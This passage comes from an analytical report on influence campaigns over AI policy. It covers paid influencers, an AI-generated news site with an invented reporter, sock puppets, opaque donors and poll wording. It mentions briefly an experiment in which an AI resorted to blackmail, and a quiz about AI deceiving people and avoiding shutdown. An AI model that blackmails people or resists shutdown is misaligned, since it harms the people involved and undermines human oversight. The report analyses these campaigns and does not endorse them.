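The Frame Fellowship was stricter, supporting about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their content in that time concerned AI's effects on society. Videos about workplace automation counted as well as videos about catastrophe, and the rule did not require any particular conclusion. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work and jobs. Still, the fellowship's closing event included a panel on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe, which suggests that the organisers hoped the fellows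 would discuss it. Followers unaware of the fellowship might assume that a sudden run of AI videos reflected the creator's own new interest.

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety announced similar plans in *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, including "strategic influencer collaborations" and emotional video advertisements. Publishing a strategy is more honest than hiding it, but viewers may still not know which videos are part of it.

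The Future of Life Institute's $8 million advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, comes closest to open persuasion. Combs (2026) named the Institute as the campaign's funder in *'Protect what's human'*. The advertisements ran on television, streaming services and websites in North Carolina and four other states, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026). Viewers know that somebody paid for a television advertisement and chose its words, but they have no such warning when a presenter they follow delivers the same message.

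### Creators whom the industry pays

Build American AI's campaign became public because an agency offered a deal to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, who described it in WIRED in May 2026. Obsolete reported that marketing agencies were offering creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. The agency suggested that creators discuss risks to jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

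The sponsor here chose both the subject and the conclusion, which is tighter control than the Frame Fellowship's 60% rule. It is unclear how much of the wording creators could choose, or how many told their followers about the payment. The staff member's remarks about subtlety suggest that the agency did not want the videos to feel like political advertising, but they do not prove that it told anyone to hide the payment.

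There may have been a second, larger set of deals. In January 2026, Johnston (2026) pointed out suspicious similarities in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers, who all opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The similar wording suggests that the influencers had a common source, but not that anyone paid them.

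Better evidence came in November from Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which concerns Urban Legend, a marketing company that recruits mainly right-wing influencers. Links in the influencers' posts usually went through a tracking address that contained a code for the influencer and the campaign. Many of the final web addresses named Urban Legend as the source of the click. The company's standard agreement, in a 2023 archived copy of its website, says that it pays creators for results such as clicks and sign-ups.

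Model Republic followed these links and found at least two dozen campaigns about AI and more than 80 influencers whom Urban Legend had probably paid to take part. Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship, but one carried an advertisement label and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

The links are good evidence of who organised the campaigns but much weaker evidence of who paid for them. Only one post was labelled with a sponsor, and that label doesn't show who paid for the others. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* says that industry groups paid all the influencers, but later concedes that nothing conclusively connects the campaigns to Nvidia. Many of the promoted articles attacked OpenAI as "woke", which OpenAI's president is unlikely to have wanted to fund. Three others took a cautious view of AI. Urban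 Legend is known for running campaigns that contradict one another, so it may have had several customers with different aims.

### An invented reporter

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for the news site The Wire by Acutus. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the email gave the title of an article Chen had supposedly not yet written, and that he asked loaded questions and would accept only written answers. Calvin sent the email to Tyler Johnston, who directs the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies and publishes Model Republic.

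In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston reported that he could find no trace of Chen. He ran all 94 of the site's articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human-written.

Such detectors make mistakes, but the site's code, which anyone could read in a web browser, supports the result. The code included a button for generating a draft story, a box for background information for the AI to use, and a box for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site's public database showed that the operators had published 42 stories that its automatic review had marked as needing revision. Acutus told readers that it offered "independent reporting". Joseph Fuller, a Harvard professor who answered its questions, wrote online that he was pleased to help a group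 of independent journalists.

As well as publishing opinions, the site contacted the clients of safety campaigner John Sherman's video production firm. Sherman had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI, and Acutus asked each client whether they would continue to work with him. Sherman's remark deserved criticism, but his clients could not have known that the questions probably came from software posing as a journalist.

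Johnston connected Acutus to the AI industry through a chain of business relationships:

- Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, wrote or shared two of the only four posts on X that linked to the site.
- Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican political consultancy, among its clients.
- The head of Targeted Victory co-founded Leading the Future.

A client is not responsible for everything its public relations firm does, so this chain is suggestive at best, and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* rightly called it "not a smoking gun". Leading the Future's reply is stronger evidence, because the group acknowledged that an outside vendor working for it seemed to have used Acutus. The group said that it had not known about the platform until the article appeared and that it had dismissed the vendor. No public evidence contradicts its claim that it did not know.

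PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* went further, saying that the site's ownership appeared to trace back to OpenAI. But only about 15% of the site's articles concerned AI, and others favoured drug makers, cryptocurrency firms and Republican candidates, so the AI industry was probably one of several customers rather than the owner.

### Two joke accounts on X

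A sock puppet is an online account whose operator pretends to be somebody else. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be enemies. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, and "Jonathan Doomer" claimed to have quit his job to warn about it.

Part of the evidence is timing. "Doomers are dumb" appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its founding documents. That account and Jonathan Doomer began posting about AI on the same day that October, around the time Build American AI started campaigning in public. Obsolete reported that Jonathan Doomer's posts included a picture of an assault rifle. If the same people ran both accounts, they invented a violent-sounding opponent who made real campaigners look dangerous.

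The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* states as fact that the super PAC funded the calls for violence. It adds that almost everyone who shared the accounts' content was affiliated with the super PAC, including its leader Josh Vlasto and Jason Kwon of OpenAI. But people can share a joke without having written or paid for it. The evidence justifies suspicion and further questions, but it doesn't establish the headline's claim.

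### Who founded Humans First?

Humans First presents itself as an "America First" group and has organised a national day of protest against data centres. The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot* alleges that a small network of effective altruists in San Francisco conceived and funded the group, recruited conservatives to front it, and still controls it. In another article, The Dossier writes that NBC News confirmed part of this account, namely that staff at the Center for AI Safety founded the group to make AI safety more appealing to conservatives.

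Jordan Schachtel, who writes the newsletter The Dossier, is not a neutral source. Model Republic identifies him as a senior policy adviser to the pro-Trump group Innovation Council Action, and found that Urban Legend's influencers had shared his articles. He also complains that the Tarbell Center, which receives money from safety donors, pays the NBC reporter's salary. If so, the reporter had little reason to invent facts that would embarrass safety campaigners, which makes the confirmation more credible.

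Virginia Heffernan, a columnist who wrote about Humans First for The New Republic, accepts, by Schachtel's account, that effective altruists fostered the group, but says they then handed it over to conservatives. She sees this as ordinary coalition-building. A handover would matter because the conservatives now running the group could speak for themselves, but it would not excuse hiding the group's origins from people who joined because they thought other conservatives had started it. Whether Humans First is astroturf depends on whether the organisers hid its origins and who controls it today.

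Humans First resembles Build American AI's list of "grassroots" supporters more than it resembles Michael Chen, who apparently did not exist. The protesters and the people on the list are real, and Schachtel himself says that much conservative scepticism about AI is sincere. In both cases, the doubt is about who brought these people together and what they knew about it.

### Misleading titles and slogans

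Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators how he had rescued a flopped video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views, according to The Inquirer.

He took the new word from a detail in Anthropic's paper, but a person who saw only the title could easily think that an AI had killed someone outside an experiment. The Inquirer does not say that any safety group paid for the video, so the video is evidence of how YouTube rewards alarming titles, not of a sponsor's instructions. ControlAI's paid collaborations had similar titles, such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

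The accuracy of such videos is harder to judge because much of their content is prediction. The Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to all of humanity. Several researchers inside the companies disagree, as the resignations and public warnings of 2026 have shown. An honest video can argue for either view, but it should tell viewers that experts are divided.

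The Future of Life Institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, says on the page announcing its campaign that AI is "already erasing human jobs" and entering people's most intimate spaces. He does not lead with extinction, although the Institute's stated mission includes steering technology away from extreme large-scale risks. That mission is public, and an organisation can care about several dangers at once, but viewers who worry about their jobs might not realise that the campaign's sponsor also wants to prohibit superintelligence.

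Build American AI has a more serious mismatch between its advertisements and its lobbying. Some of the advertisements said that "Congress must act now" or asked for a national standard, so viewers could easily have thought that the group wanted more regulation. But Transformer found that the group's template letter for supporters asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". People who wanted stricter rules may therefore have joined a list that the group uses to argue for looser ones.

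### Donors without names

Election advertisements must name the committee that paid for them, but viewers may learn little from the name. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative". The advertisement's closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Few viewers would guess from the name that American Mission belongs to an AI industry network. Public First's super PACs, the Republican Defending Our Values and the Democratic Jobs and Democracy, have equally uninformative names.

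A super PAC's disclosures reveal little about the original donors when the money comes through a 501(c)(4). Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), gave at least $5.5 million to its network's super PACs, so their filings name Public First Action rather than its donors.

Since Anthropic had barred its gift from being used in elections, Transformer concluded that the money must have come from other donors. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors, although it lists accountability and transparency as its most important AI policy issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had openly given $500,000 to the network, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

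When Transformer published its findings, no other AI-related 501(c)(4) was sending money to super PACs. Leading the Future's main super PAC disclosed all its donors, so the industry network was the more transparent of the two about election money.

The industry hides more of its money for issue advertising. Build American AI received $500,000 from Leading the Future in 2025 but does not name its other donors, and neither does Innovation Council Action. Even when donors are named, the names can be misleading. Perplexity is barred from spending on elections because it is a government contractor, but it gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI.

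OpenAI's role is the most disputed. The company says that it has no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and has not given them "funding or any other support". Its president, Greg Brockman, says he donated in a personal capacity. Obsolete gives several reasons for doubt:

- Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, helped to set up Leading the Future. He says he is not involved in its daily work.
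- Brockman told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission.
- In June 2026 Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, sent a text message to a Transformer reporter in which he referred to OpenAI as a funder. The company again denied it.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, so his message does not prove that the company paid. But even if OpenAI's denial is accurate, it leaves out that the company's president was one of the largest donors and that its chief political strategist helped create the network. If Brockman's gifts count as OpenAI's, then Dario Amodei's personal gift to Public First counts as Anthropic's. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has also given money in its own name and announced it.

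### Who attacked Coxon's warning?

Johnston also investigated the response to Jacob Coxon's resignation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that had promoted criticism of AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine kinds of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left", and plotted how often each appeared.

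Every kind of attack rose sharply after Coxon's announcement. Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. He names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who regard fear of AI as industry hype.

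These figures show that people with an interest in light regulation were among the loudest critics, but they do not establish that there was a coordinated campaign. Johnston searched for particular attacks and then studied accounts that had promoted them, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how much of the public's criticism came from that network. The study also has no matching analysis of safety advocates, whose ties might look just as dense.

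The timing of the criticism is also weak evidence that it was organised. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, according to Fortune (2026), and Coxon's drew at least 16 times as many. A warning with that much more reach will attract far more criticism whether or not anyone organises it. Townhall made the same kind of inference about the other side when it noted how quickly professional advocates had shared Coxon's announcement. Anyone who rejects one of these arguments should reject the other. When Andreessen Horowitz criticises regulation under its own name, it is not using others to conceal its role.

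Johnston has a stake in the dispute. Tom's Hardware describes the Midas Project as an AI safety non-profit, and OpenAI has subpoenaed it. Johnston says an anonymous account with AI-generated posts has attacked him personally. One reader of his Acutus article complained that Model Republic did not disclose its writers or funders.

His stake matters more for the study of posts, which relies on his choice of search terms, accounts and categories, than for the findings about Acutus. Anyone could inspect the code behind Acutus, and Leading the Future's reply supported his account of it. He acknowledges that well-funded groups promote warnings about AI, and his statement that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets" accepts the symmetry objection if taken literally.

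Most of the detailed evidence of industry deception comes from Johnston and his collaborators, while the main accusation against Humans First comes from a man with ties to an industry group. Each side has investigated its opponents more closely than itself. No case like Michael Chen's is known among safety groups. This is some evidence that there has not been one, but it would be stronger if an independent investigator had looked equally hard at both sides.

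### The five questions side by side

Here, "documented" means that public records, the organisation itself or direct reporting support the claim, and "alleged" means that the claim rests mainly on inference or on an accuser with a stake in the matter.

| Question | Side | Documented | Alleged | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the audience learn who the sponsor is? | Safety | The Future of Life Institute publicly claims its advertising campaign | | Whether each paid video named its sponsor |
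| | Industry | One influencer post named Build American AI | Urban Legend paid for many posts that did not say so | Who hired Urban Legend for most of its AI campaigns |
| Who controls the script? | Safety | The Frame Fellowship required 60% of content to concern AI's effects on society | | Who approved the scripts of ControlAI's paid videos |
| | Industry | An agency suggested themes about Chinese AI and offered $5,000 a video | | How much of the wording creators could choose |
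| Are the speakers who they claim to be? | Safety | | Effective altruists founded Humans First and still control it | What its members knew about its origins |
| | Industry | Leading the Future said a vendor appeared to have used Acutus, a site with an invented reporter | Build American AI has links to two sock puppets | Who ran the two accounts |
| Are the claims accurate? | Safety | Spartz retitled a video from "blackmail" to "murder" | | How often paid videos mention that experts disagree |
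| | Industry | Build American AI asked Congress to act while opposing "unnecessary regulations" | | How many supporters misunderstood its aims |
| Can the public find out who the donors are? | Safety | Public First Action passed on at least $5.5 million without naming the donors | | Who gave it |
| | Industry | Leading the Future's main super PAC names its donors, but Build American AI does not | OpenAI itself funds Build American AI, which the company denies | Who else funds Build American AI |

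## Whether campaigners' polls can be trusted

Polls that AI safety campaigners pay for usually agree with independent ones on the direction of public opinion. Most Americans want AI regulated, and far more want it to slow down than to speed up. The percentages sometimes differ, mainly because of the question wording and answer options. The biggest difference is in emphasis, because each sponsor publicises the results that help its cause. The industry's polls agree less with other polling. They find majorities for a single national AI policy, but other polls find majorities against stopping states from making their own AI rules.

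These polls do not settle whether the public would support building superintelligence. Independent pollsters mostly ask about AI in general, and the most detailed figures on superintelligence come from the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit it.

### Four ways to shape a result

A sponsor can shape a poll without falsifying anything. It can choose the wording of the questions, the information people read before answering, the answers on offer, and the results to publicise. Hiring a respected polling firm does not prevent this. YouGov has polled for CBS News, but also for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution about AI, and for the Institute for Family Studies, which signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

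The wording of a poll question can make one answer hard to refuse. Cicero Institute's *Voters Weigh in on AI and America’s Future* asked likely voters whether it should be easier or harder for companies to develop AI that helps find cures for rare diseases. Someone who wants strict AI laws could still answer "easier". Campaigners for regulation also use questions that are easy to agree with. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* describes an October 2026 poll for the advocacy group Guardrails Action, in which 60% to 65% of likely voters in three states agreed that AI "could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity". By contrast, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 37% were concerned that AI could end the human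 race. Some people may have changed their minds between the two polls, but it is also easier to agree that something could eventually happen than to say it worries you.

Earlier questions can influence answers to later ones. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), respondents chose between six pairs of statements before they reached a question on superintelligence. Each pair put an appealing case for restraint beside a less appealing case for speed. One set human control and "a dependable off-switch" against the view that "AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter", and 77% chose human control. The Institute could have measured the effect of this order by asking half the sample about superintelligence first.

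The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland takes more care. It gives respondents briefings and arguments for and against each proposal, which experts on both sides have reviewed. *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (RCR Wireless, 2025) reports that in the program's 2025 survey, 59% to 69% agreed with arguments against stifling innovation, and 77% to 84% agreed with arguments for preventing harm in advance. Many people found both sides convincing, so a sponsor who presented only one side could expect a majority to agree with it.

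A poll's results also depend on which answers it offers. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of voters preferred to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares this with a survey that also let people say the pace was fine. In that survey, only 49% said AI development was too fast, while 30% said the pace was fine and 19% were not sure.

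Industry poll results may also depend on the question and the answers offered. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, reported in *New poll* (2025) that 49% of voters wanted Congress to make decisions on AI policy, compared with 17% for the president and 14% for someone else. Three weeks later, Fox News asked voters who should regulate AI, and 24% chose Congress from a longer list that included state governments and the technology industry.

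Finally, sponsors choose which results to highlight. In its 2025 poll, the Future of Life Institute asked people to rate several approaches to AI separately, so they could support more than one. The Institute's summary features the 73% who supported slow, heavily regulated development and the 64% who supported an immediate pause. The Institute's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), also shows that regulation "like software" was more popular than the pause and was the most popular approach among men, but the summary omits this result.

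Hardin quotes Max Tegmark as saying in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark got this number by subtracting the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, so it includes people who were unsure and the roughly 11% who were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. To its credit, the Institute published the full report, so anyone can check the claim.

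### How the results compare

Campaigners don't find larger majorities for regulation than independent pollsters do. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, which the Miami Herald covered, 68% supported a government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. *On Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) found that 80% of Americans favoured a new federal agency for AI. Fox News (2026) found that 80% would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The questions differ, so the campaigners' lower figure doesn't prove that they were more careful, but there is no sign that they inflated support for regulation.

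Gallup found that the same share, 80%, favored keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. It ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google CEO Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. A sponsor with that aim had little reason to want a large majority to accept slower development.

The size of the majority varies more on the pace of AI. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% called it too fast, below the AI Policy Institute's 72% for slowing down. A Politico poll in April 2026 had found only 44%, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). The polling firm, Public First, is not the super PAC network of the same name. The attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation came between the two 2026 polls, so different questions may explain only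 part of the 20-point gap.

Industry polling is harder to compare. In Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), Nathan Leamer of Build American AI claims "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach, but neither his group nor Leading the Future appears to have published a poll to support this. The nearest equivalents are TechNet's poll and one described in Reyner's *Fabrizio Poll* (2025), which was for Building America's Future, a separate group from Build American AI.

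| Sponsor or pollster | Question | Result | Sample, date and mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable, 16% through normal business or as fast as possible | 2,000 adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025, online |
| Future of Life Institute | Should superintelligence be "prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on safety, "with strong public support"? | 69% agree, 9% disagree, 24% not sure | 1,004 likely voters, 19 to 20 February 2026, online |
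| AI Policy Institute, in the Miami Herald | Should the government create a "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before wide release? | 68% support | 1,007 likely voters, 10 to 11 June 2026 |
| TechNet | Do voters want a single national AI development policy? | 75% do | 1,978 registered voters, 22 to 24 November 2025, online |
| Building America's Future, in Reyner | Is it better to have one national standard, or for each state to set its own? | 53% national, 33% state | 1,000 registered voters, 15 to 17 December 2025 |
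| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Adults, published October 2026 |
| Gallup | Keep safety rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop as quickly as possible? | 80% keep rules, 9% develop quickly, 11% unsure | Adults, 2025 |
| Pew, in the Los Angeles Times | Are people concerned that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI? | 58% are | Adults, published April 2025 |
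| Fox News | Should protecting public interests or promoting innovation take priority? | 80% public interests, 19% innovation | 1,002 registered voters, 15 to 18 May 2026, telephone and online |

An academic experiment suggests why almost every sponsor finds a majority. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. After a balanced account of AI's risks and benefits, participants compared pairs of regulatory proposals that differed in their aim, who would enforce them, and whether they were national or international. Participants chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. But when they rated proposals one at a time, even the less popular kinds scored above the scale's midpoint.

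People seem to approve of most reasonable-sounding rules for AI, so a sponsor who asks about a single rule can expect a majority to support it, whether it is a safety review or a national standard. Such a poll shows that people find the rule acceptable, but not that they prefer it to the alternatives.

### Criticism of the AI Policy Institute

Published criticism of the AI Policy Institute's poll wording is hard to find, and so is any reply from the institute. The most pointed criticism of AI polling concerns Blue Rose Research, the Democratic firm of the pollster David Shor. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), published by the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses the firm of using leading questions and false choices. It says Blue Rose presented a false claim about AI's effect on employment and then measured how well it moved voters towards Democrats. Such a test can help a candidate choose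 a message, but it is a poor guide to what voters already thought. Even so, ITIF writes, "None of this means the underlying public anxieties about AI are manufactured."

The complaint about false choices could also apply to the AI Policy Institute's question on slowing down or speeding up. However, when the institute asked a more detailed version of that question, the share that wanted to speed up rose from 8% to 15%, but the share that wanted to slow down stayed at 72%. In September 2023 the institute also worded the argument that America must build powerful AI before China in five different ways, and most people rejected the argument each time, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. One odd phrase is therefore unlikely to explain the results, although the institute commissioned every version.

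The institute also presents its findings as a call to action. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), which reports a survey of 2,830 likely voters in closely fought House districts, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says that voters' message is clear and that "we need AI legislation now". But legislators cannot determine which law to pass from support for safeguards alone. For example, days before the June question about reviews, President Trump had signed an order asking companies to submit their models for review voluntarily. People could answer yes whether they wanted his voluntary scheme or a compulsory one.

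### Slower AI and one national standard

AP-NORC found that 64% of people think AI is moving too fast, and TechNet found that 75% want a single national policy. If both figures describe the same public, at least 39% of people must hold both views, which are compatible even though the results seem to favor opposite sides. A nurse who thinks hospitals are adopting AI too quickly might want one strict national law so that patients in every state get the same protection. TechNet would count her as a supporter of its position, although she might oppose the law it wanted.

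TechNet also benefited from asking about a "patchwork" of state laws, which few people want. In its *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025), 69% agreed that such a patchwork would entrench big AI developers and hurt small ones. Building America's Future used plainer wording and found a smaller majority, 53%, for a national standard.

Polls find the opposite majority when the question is about taking power away from the states. In a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, 57% opposed and 19% supported a move in Congress to block state AI rules (EIN Presswire, 2025). In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI*, 59% opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation, and 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. TechNet asked respondents to choose between national and state rules, which could hide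 this preference for both.

Common Sense Media wrote a leading question of its own. It found that 70% thought Congress should not stop states from regulating because this could weaken protections for children. Respondents could hardly disagree without seeming indifferent to children. But opposition to blocking state laws also appears in the answers to the two plainer questions, so the finding does not depend on this one.

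Majority support for slower AI or a national standard does not show what people would accept on superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a ban or only longer testing, and a national standard could prohibit superintelligence or clear the way for it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in September. People wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Respondents did not have to choose between slowing down and staying ahead, though the two may prove incompatible.

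### Would people accept superintelligence?

The public buy-in test would apply after scientists had agreed that superintelligence was safe, so a useful poll would measure what people would think at that point. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll comes closest to this. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI and rated six possible benefits and six risks. This was fairly balanced, although the description included the claim that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

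The Institute's best-known result is that 64% were against developing superhuman AI for now. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides this figure into 30% who said that nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it once it was confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Another 16% already accepted development under current conditions. Taken at face value, these answers mean that about half the public would accept superintelligence if it were shown to be safe. The poll therefore supports the campaigners' claim that most people do not want it built now, but it does not show that most people would always refuse.

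In a later question, from February 2026, 69% of likely voters agreed with a prohibition on superintelligence worded almost identically to the Statement on Superintelligence. This does not settle the matter, because agreeing that the public should have to approve something is different from approving or rejecting it. The question also made scientific consensus and public support joint conditions for lifting the prohibition, so it is unclear which one people cared about. Another 24% were not sure, more than for any of the four neighbouring questions about human control of AI.

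The Institute also suggests that opposition grows with knowledge. In the 2025 poll, 72% of people who scored high on a quiz about AI's abilities opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it may partly have measured exposure to safety campaigns. The results were different for other measures of expertise, with 46% of people who said they had advanced or expert knowledge and 52% of those who worked in AI supporting unrestricted development of advanced AI.

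### Large majorities and low salience

Majorities this large do not mean that people care much about AI compared with other issues. Fox News found in May 2026 that nearly eight in ten voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. But in Shor's ranking of issues that autumn, AI came 22nd, about level with crime. thezvi, who supports slowing AI down, concedes that AI's salience remains low. People can honestly call AI regulation urgent when a pollster asks only about AI, and still care more about prices or health care when they vote.

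Few people were following the campaigns either. In the April Politico poll, only 9% had heard of Leading the Future, while 48% had heard of the National Rifle Association.

Low salience is a problem for the public buy-in test because "strong" support could mean a large majority or a deeply committed one. In the February poll, only 45% strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until the two conditions were met, while 67% strongly agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. People who have thought little about superintelligence may also change their answers more easily once a campaign reaches them.

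## Whether the campaigns changed what people think

Americans had mostly become wary of AI by 2023, before campaigners began paying video makers to reach them. People in several countries without a comparable campaign are about as worried, and the dangers that worry the public most are not the ones safety donors first paid to publicise. The videos and advertisements of 2025 and 2026 therefore probably explain little of the general distrust. The evidence is less clear about the fear of extinction, and about the effect of the 2023 open letters, which appeared in the year concern rose most sharply.

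### When concern rose

If campaigns turned the public against AI, concern should have risen when the campaigning did. The best way to check is with a question that an independent pollster has repeated for years. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the newest wave, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. The table shows the whole series beside some events of each year.

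| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Events of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | Two open letters warn about AI, and Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | ControlAI pays YouTube creators, and the Future of Life Institute starts funding them |
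| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | The Institute advertises on television, and *The AI Doc* is released |

Concern rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed within two points of its 2023 level since. Most campaigning for a mass audience came later. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, written in late 2025, describes a movement that had worked mainly through jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks, and had turned to protests, hunger strikes and other visible campaigning only in the previous two years. Even then, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said her group's protests were often very small.

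A flat line does not prove the later campaigns did nothing. Without them, concern might have fallen as people got used to chatbots, which far more Americans use now than in 2024. Pew's question also cannot detect a person going from worried to terrified, because they would choose "more concerned" both times. But anyone who says the paid videos created American distrust has to explain why most of it existed before them.

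The accusers have a better case if they blame the open letters. Donor-funded non-profits organised both letters, which made headlines in the year when concern jumped. But ChatGPT was also spreading at the time, and millions of people were seeing for the first time what the technology could do. Pew's yearly figures cannot separate the effect of the letters from that of ChatGPT.

Young adults are an exception to the flat trend. Among Americans aged 30 and over, concern rose mainly in the first two years of the series, but among those under 30 it has kept rising and reached 55% in 2026, a majority for the first time. Online creators often have young audiences, so if they were changing minds, the results would look roughly like this. Worry about jobs could also explain the rise. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, and many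 people that age are looking for their first job.

### When people turned against data centres

Opinion moved much faster on data centres. Change Research (2026) found a majority against local data centres in December 2025, before the change that Lichtenberg dates to February and March 2026. Lichtenberg cites Gallup and two other pollsters, but Gallup first asked its question that March, so its poll could not show a change. The next table combines results from Change Research, Gallup and the energy news site Heatmap. Heatmap's first two waves come from hi-tech.ua's *Record opposition*, and a later one comes from Common Dreams.

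| Date | Poll | Support a local data centre | Oppose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Change Research | 51% | 26% |
| September 2025 | Heatmap, in hi-tech.ua | 43% | 42% |
| December 2025 | Change Research | 36% | 52% |
| February 2026 | Heatmap, in hi-tech.ua | 27% | 51% |
| March 2026 | Gallup (2026) | 27% | 71% |
| April 2026 | Change Research | 25% to 26% | 65% |
| About a year after Heatmap's first wave | Heatmap, in Common Dreams | | 75% |

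Support was therefore falling through most of 2025, before Social Change Lab ran its British trial in March 2026. In that trial, environmental damage moved people to act more than any other harm. Campaigners who took up data centres because of that result were following public opinion, at least in the United States.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to a local data centre had risen by 12 points since March 2026, while Americans' expectations of AI and their views on regulating it had barely changed. If a campaign against AI as a whole had caused that opposition, one would expect those broader views to have worsened too.

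The reasons people give are mostly local and practical. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Environmental harm came first at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%, distrust of AI and its industry at 13%, and utility bills at 10%. A larger survey by the consultancy Milltown Partners, covered by Fortune (2026), found that 67% of voters pointed to rising energy bills. The gap between 10% and 67% may come from the method, since people often agree with a reason on a list that they would not have thought to mention.

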